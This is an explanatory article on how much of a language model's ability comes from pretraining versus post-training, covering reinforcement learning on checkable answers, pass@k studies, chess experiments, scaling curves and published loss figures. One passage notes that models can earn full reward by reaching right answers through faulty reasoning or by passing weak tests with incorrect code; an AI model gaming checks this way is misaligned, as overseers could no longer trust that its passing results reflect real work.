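Lambert accepts that post-training mostly draws on what the base model learned in pretraining, but he rejects the word "superficial" because post-training can still raise scores enormously. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team then spends the season improving the aerodynamics, and can gain more from that than it gained from the new chassis. He cites OLMoE, an open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 when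 its developers improved the later stages of training and left most of pretraining unchanged.

### How much information a model needs

Part of this disagreement comes from vague words. "Knowledge" and "format" have no agreed meaning, so each side can count the same result in its favour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the help of a given model:

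C(s | model) = the smallest length of P such that P, using the model, scores at least s.

The program P can contain a prompt, compressed training examples with code to train on them, or changes to the model's parameters. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. If a short program is enough, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. Nobody can compute the minimum length, because a shorter program might always exist, so the published lengths are upper limits.

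Some of these programs are tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. The pretraining data, by comparison, took up terabytes. The base model could evidently do most of this mathematics already.

The last part of the improvement took far more information. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about as large as the model itself, so the program in effect supplied a new set of parameters. The version its developers had post-trained reached 82.8%, and a program of about a kilobyte was enough to get close to that score. Post-training also raised the best score on a test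 of following precise instructions from 49.6% to 70.5%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that post-training makes it easy to reach. They caution that the developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included the training data for both tests in post-training, which could explain part of the effect. The measure also counts only the length of the extra program, so it leaves out anything that post-training writes into the model's parameters. It therefore can't distinguish a model that learned new mathematics in post-training from one that only became easier to prompt. The 24-point rise in SmolLM3's best score suggests that some learning took place.

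### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The strongest challenge to the hypothesis came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this method widely known. DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without any SFT to show it how to reason. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had separated its reasoning from that answer. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its solutions also grew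 much longer, and it began to check and correct its own work. For R1, DeepSeek added SFT on worked solutions and a later round of training that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is simpler than PPO because it needs no value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

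Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer only about 15% of the time.

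This differs from RLHF mainly in the source of the reward. Training for too long against a reward model leads to over-optimisation, but flattery and length don't affect a check that the answer is 391. Developers can therefore train for longer, and many leave out the KL penalty. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). This was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, compared with 1.6% for the largest InstructGPT.

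Training on checkable answers has its own weaknesses. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward, and code can pass a weak set of tests without being correct. The method also can't directly improve how a model writes advertisements or condolence letters, which have no answer key.

### Pass@k, or what a model can do in many attempts

R1-Zero's base model may have been unable to solve most of the contest problems until training gave it new ability, or it may already have been able to solve them occasionally, and training made those successes common.

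Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its pass@100 is about 87%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

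Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose that a test has two problems and that training makes a model much better at one but abandons the approach that occasionally solved the other:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

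Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions always did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results, although most of the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

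The same thing happened during a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems to check whether the correct answers were just guesses. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME, this was true of 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

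Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions its base model could already find, but does not give it new ones. As further evidence, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. Some of the base models' solutions to AIME problems were already long and included self-correction, which had seemed new in R1-Zero.

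Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Its new ability came from those solutions. Distillation is also a form of post-training, so the result counts against the claim that post-training as a whole teaches only format.

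Pass@k has limits as a measure of ability. Knowing that one of 256 solutions is right is of little use to someone who can't tell which one. For most purposes, raising the success rate on one attempt from 2% to 60% is as useful as adding a new ability. A base model also gives every possible solution a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it could in principle write any proof. Comparing models by pass@k therefore makes sense only for numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

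Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggested that longer training, better exploration or practice with tools and other programs might give different results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes one method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approach reliable. The teacher is probably essential, so the result fits the contrast between distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning.

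### Chess moves that were nearly absent

Researchers rarely know exactly what was in a language model's pretraining data, and they can seldom check each step of its reasoning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided both problems by using chess. They pretrained small transformers (5 million to 1 billion parameters) to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

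For each position, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to choose each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves that it already favoured, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often made a wrong move that the model had favoured from the start more likely. Both effects became more common as the puzzles got harder.

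The harmful effect helps explain why pass@k can stop improving. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 substantially, but pass@16 barely changed and in some cases fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A move with a probability of 4% is "nearly absent" in one attempt but has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the model could already find it. Low probabilities matter more when a solution takes several steps. If a puzzle needs three moves and the model gives each a probability of 4%, it will find the solution about once in 16,000 attempts. Raising each probability to 50% would make that one attempt in eight. A model might learn each kind of move from shorter puzzles and then combine them to solve longer ones it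 had almost no chance of solving before. Reinforcement learning would then have created an ability in every practical sense, even though each part of it came from pretraining. The flat pass@16 scores suggest that this did not happen often in these experiments, and the trained models still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

### Pretraining loss predicts the result

Shen and colleagues also asked how much pretraining affects the outcome of reinforcement learning. They ran it from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and fitted a straight line to each run:

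score = R + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference level. R is the score at that level, and B is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the reference level rose. (At 1, ranking the models by loss would give the same order as ranking them by score.) Loss predicted the score after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted the score before any. SFT may therefore have hidden differences between base models that reinforcement learning then revealed.

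Models that had trained on more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between B and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Model size had a smaller effect on the rate of improvement.

These results imply that a developer with little compute should use nearly all of it for pretraining, since reinforcement learning adds little to a weakly pretrained model. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with the compute budget. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% over the range of budgets tested.

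This chess setup has only 81 tokens and every position has a best move, so the exact numbers won't carry over to language. The researchers checked the general pattern by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applying reinforcement learning at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with lower loss reached higher final scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

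### Relevant text mattered more than size

A larger model and more data both lower pretraining loss, but they may not prepare a model equally well for reinforcement learning. To compare the two, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and then trained two variants from scratch. One was the same size but trained on an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning. The other had 4 billion parameters and trained on the original text.

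On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smaller original both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from that training. The extra mathematical text made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger and lengthened pretraining by only a fifth, while the larger model took about four times as much compute to train as the original.

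Qi and colleagues found that later training can require relevant text in pretraining to work well. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of general web pages and then applied SFT on mathematics problems. The model solved 6% of a corrected version of GSM8K. It solved 21% when they added a second stage of pretraining before SFT, with 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion tokens of general text to limit forgetting. Reinforcement learning helped more as the amount of mathematical text grew. Without that text, reinforcement learning sometimes made the model worse than SFT alone.

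Model size also mostly affected the starting point in their experiments. After 160 billion tokens of general pretraining and the extra mathematics, reinforcement learning raised accuracy in mathematics from 12.8% to 17.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 22.0% to 27.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained only about one point more, but finished ten points ahead.

Bansal and colleagues offer a different explanation for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, suggesting that SFT reduces the range of solutions a model tries. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K both rose, but when they applied SFT first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. SFT also lowered their models' scores on tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left those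 scores almost unchanged.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments. The studies differ in two other ways that may matter. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model sometimes needed more than that to overtake the model trained with reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model had also learned much less mathematics beforehand, so it had more room to improve. Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of one version, which had been trained on only 4 billion tokens, from about 2% to 18%, although some runs that started from such early versions failed completely.

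The number of solutions used in SFT also affects the result. Bansal and colleagues' standard SFT used one worked solution per problem. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone had a higher pass@32 on GSM8K than either reinforcement learning alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Varied examples from people or stronger models can add to a model's abilities, but few developers have that many good solutions per problem.

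### How returns to reinforcement learning level off

If reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common, its benefits should run out once the model reliably solves the problems within its reach. Khatri and colleagues measured how this happens in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

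score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the score is 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 20,000, 54% after 40,000 and about 57% after 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional GPU-hours as the last and raises the score by less. Pretraining loss also falls more slowly as compute grows, but its power law shows no comparable ceiling within the range developers have tested.

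The curve is useful for planning. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. It also showed which methods looked good early but levelled off sooner.

The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last step raised it from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss formula also raised it substantially, while most other common adjustments affected only how fast the model reached it. A run that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached the limit of its ability, because a better method might take the same base model further. The data may also have contributed to the limit, since the model trained repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 problems.

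A larger base model also raised the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, ranks model size as the most powerful of the scaling methods Khatri and colleagues tried. Their larger model, a version of Llama 4 that uses only some of its parameters for each token, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

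Shen and colleagues' straight line and this S-shaped curve are compatible, because the middle of the curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both fit the available runs very well, and that the curve usually levels off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. A short run can therefore show how fast a model is improving, but not where the improvement will stop. Predictions from either formula were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, and less reliable for programming and planning.

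## Dividing the credit between pretraining and later training, 2023 to 2026

In experiments on small models, researchers can change one stage of training and keep the rest the same. Outsiders can rarely do this with the largest models, because most developers keep the base versions private. Estimates of how much each stage contributed to those models therefore rely on less direct evidence. Some researchers have estimated how much additional pretraining compute would produce the same gains as methods applied after pretraining. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their main models, which researchers can compare with the models' test scores.

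### Converting gains into pretraining compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C is the compute that went into the model and C′ is the compute at which an unimproved model would match it. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points on some benchmark. A method that adds 7 points is then worth 10^0.7, or about five times the compute.

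Davidson and colleagues applied the unit to published results, without running experiments of their own, for five kinds of method: tool use, better prompts, software that organises a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These methods include more than post-training, since a better prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers tend to publish methods that worked and to test them on benchmarks that favour them, so the typical gain is probably smaller than these estimates.

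The gain from later training, expressed as a multiple of pretraining compute, depends heavily on what one measures, as the InstructGPT results from 2022 show. GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about 135 times the compute. Labellers preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, so by that measure, training on demonstrations and feedback was equivalent to more than 135 times the compute. On HellaSwag, however, that training raised the small model's score by 0.9 points, while 135 times the compute raised it by 24.1. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the training was equivalent to 135^(0.9/24.1), or about 1.2, times the compute. On the reading test DROP, the small model lost 1.5 points, which is equivalent to halving its compute.

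### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers had long treated their models' pretraining losses as trade secrets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published such figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) because he wants developers to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, with loss as one of the measures. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

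OpenAI measured the loss of the base models behind 13 of its models on the same test set, drawn from its own code and kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in November 2026, and to 0.732 for a model the company had not released.

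If these losses are in nats, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a perplexity of 2.1. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the true next token rose from 37% to 47%. Both perplexities are far below GPT-3's on ordinary prose, mainly because code is more predictable than prose.

The decline was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 lower than that of the 2024 model GPT-4o. A fall of that size would take six and a half years at the first rate and eleven months at the second.

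The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the change of pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. One likely reason for the range is that the early decline was not steady either. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3, a model from April 2025, so a single straight line fits neither period well. The second line covers only a few months of models.

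Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. His evidence is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart. He makes one exception for GPT-4.5, a larger base model from early 2025.

This reading of the loss figures is reasonable but probably gives pretraining too little credit. Better pretraining methods can let a developer reach the same loss at lower cost, which doesn't appear on a chart of loss against time. GPT-4o cost far less to use than GPT-4 while matching its loss, which suggests a gain of this kind. A base model that is cheaper to run also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model writes millions of answers during that stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still)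 not plateauing*, takes the newer figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving, and would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI's chart doesn't include.

Some of the chart's shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the losses may not correct for this. Longer tokens contain more text and are harder to predict. If the same code took 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted it exactly as well as before would have a loss per token of 1.01 instead of 0.91. Such an error could hide real progress between the two models, but it could not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokens changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

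### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Anthropic replied within two weeks, publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, values loss as a research tool and a way to forecast how strong a model will be, but points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

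To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared losses with scores on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI built the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple form of the method, a model with capability K has an expected score of

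1 / (1 + e^(−a × (K − D)))

on a benchmark, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27% and one with a capability of 149 should score 71%. A computer program looks for the values of K, D and a that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

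Anthropic has its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. The fullest account of Anthropic's charts is in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology publication:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
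| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
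| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared. Each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes, and in its own units, so a Claude model's loss of 0.279 does not mean it predicts text better than GPT-4o. The index scores are only roughly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. Comparisons within a company are much more reliable.

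OpenAI trained o1 and o3, its first reasoning models, with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their losses are almost the same as GPT-4o's, but their test scores were 15.5 and 22 points higher, respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In this period, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised test scores about twice as much as a larger pretraining run did.

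The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 could be very large in Davidson and colleagues' unit. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, and this alone produced its 10 extra points, then a 22-point gain would take 10^2.2, or about 160, times the compute. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so the real figure could be very different. GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than GPT-4o, and if some of its 10 points came from that, pretraining added fewer than 10.

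The three Claude Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. Most of that rise, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Among the 2026 models, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the unreleased August model despite a worse loss, a smaller reversal like that of GPT-4.5 and o3. The difference is only 1.6 points, and Anthropic may not have finished training the unreleased model to the same standard.

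The same fall in loss does not always come with the same gain in ability. Each fall of 0.01 went with a gain of 3.6 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but only 1.9 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra presumably also benefited from another year and a half of work on reinforcement learning.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't limit how far a model can exceed it. A model that predicts text well will be at least fairly capable after ordinary post-training, but more reinforcement learning can take it much further. This fits the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which loss predicted the final score almost perfectly when models had equal amounts of reinforcement learning. By contrast, o3 had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o.

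Loss is also an imperfect measure of pretraining quality. It can change with how quickly parameter updates shrink at the end of pretraining, or with whether the training text has the same format as the test set. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such choices could raise the loss without weakening the finished model.

### Human feedback, checkable answers and longer reasoning

The comparison at equal loss measures the combined effect of everything after pretraining, and human feedback may account for very little of it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been trained on human preferences, and o1 and o3 mainly added reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the long reasoning it produces. The index also consists of benchmarks with right answers, so it doesn't measure improvements in tone or in how well an answer suits the person who asked. Human feedback had added little to GPT-4's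 results on exams, which also have right answers.

Longer reasoning is the harder factor to separate. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which takes more compute than replying at once. A higher score could therefore come from a better model or from more compute on each question. The difference affects cost because a developer pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model.

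In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning from the gains from longer reasoning. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plots accuracy on contest mathematics against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for answering. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both charts on a logarithmic scale, but about twice as steeply in the second. A tenfold increase in reasoning therefore raised accuracy about as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning scales poorly and mainly helps by letting models use longer reasoning productively.

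A good reply to the first half of this conclusion is that a model has to learn to use long reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned this during reinforcement learning. Extra tokens may help a model very little if it can't notice its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning should therefore get some of the credit for the gains that appear only when the model reasons for longer.

Suppose a model has these scores:

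| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 60% |

Together, the two changes add 40 points. Reinforcement learning accounts for 10 of them if it is counted first and 35 if it is counted second, which leaves 30 or 5 for longer reasoning. Both splits are correct because most of the gain appears only when the model has both changes. Credit is hard to divide between pretraining and post-training for the same reason. In several experiments, reinforcement learning did little for weakly pretrained models, so part of o3's lead over GPT-4o also depends on the quality of the base model.

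OpenAI's figures show a sharp fall in loss in 2026. If loss reflects ability, the capability indexes should have started rising faster too, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's did. In a research note of 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. Progress in using extra tokens could have kept test scores rising while loss was flat. If that progress then slowed as loss began to fall, the indexes could have kept rising at much the same pace throughout.

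This is a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that letting a model reason step by step does not reduce its perplexity, which makes it more plausible that the two abilities are distinct. Reasoning evidently helps a model solve a problem but does not help it predict the next token of someone else's code.

The test set could also explain some of the puzzle. It contains only OpenAI's code, while the indexes cover many subjects. Adding more code to the pretraining text, for example, might lower this loss a good deal without helping the model much with medicine or law. To check this, OpenAI would need to publish losses on other kinds of text.

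### When progress sped up

If reinforcement learning and long reasoning added so much, progress should have accelerated when developers began to use them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found roughly this. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

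Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested the claim more carefully. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to past results, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and compared how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's measure and a separate index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

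The timing supports this only loosely. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch AI's index. A break fitted to a few dozen models could easily be off by several months, but other things also changed in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss is stronger evidence. It hardly moved in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, so better prediction of text can't explain why the scores of OpenAI's models began to rise faster.

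Results for separate companies also point to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's best scores rose at a steady rate until late 2025 and then also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, at different times, and nostalgebraist suggests that both did so when they adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

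This simple explanation would make the second acceleration less mysterious. Many commentators had instead attributed it to AI systems that help with AI research. OpenAI's flat losses rule out better pretraining as an explanation for 2024, but Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, so better pretraining could have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in 2025.

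Whether pretraining progress has sped up is also disputed, and Anthropic's figures are only weak evidence that it has. Its models' loss fell by about 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the unreleased model of November 2026. The second rate is about 1.7 times the first, compared with about seven times for OpenAI, and it covers only seven months. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling.

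*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the fall in OpenAI's loss came mostly from clearing a backlog, not from a lasting change of pace. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a base model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power that it couldn't use before. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by an average of about 0.04 a year.

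The writer presents this as the default explanation that others should have to disprove, which seems fair given how few models the faster trend covers. If most of the decline came from a backlog, it should slow once the backlog is gone. Pachocki expects otherwise, and thinks a similar run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Base and post-trained models at equal compute

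*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a wider sample than the loss curves, which cover two companies. It draws on results from public leaderboards and new tests to estimate what a given amount of pretraining compute makes possible. For each level of compute, the researchers estimated a capability boundary, a score that only the best few post-trained models reach. If the boundary is set at 95%, 95% of the models built with that much compute score below it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these boundaries and compared it with the scores of the original base models.

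Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less. The score boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training better than it predicts the base model's score.

This fits Vergara-Browne and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. It also suggests why the credit differs so much between studies. When researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version, most of the visible gain seems to come from post-training, but when they compare the best post-trained models at two levels of compute, the gain seems to come from pretraining.

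Part of the smoothness may come from the method. Developers and hobbyists have post-trained some popular base models in hundreds of ways, and the best of those results depends less on luck than a single base model's score does. The researchers also assumed a curve that can only rise. Because they studied existing models rather than training new ones, the results may partly reflect that companies that spend more on pretraining are also better at post-training.

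### What scale means now

In 2020, scale meant a larger network, more text and more compute, and these grew together closely enough that one number could summarize all three. That number has since become less informative, because developers have learned to get more from the same compute and now use more of their compute outside pretraining.

Epoch AI estimates that the first effect, gains in efficiency, cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of six each year. Ho and colleagues derived the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that also introduced the method behind the index. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in one year takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. If the rate held from 2023 to 2026, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2023 methods.

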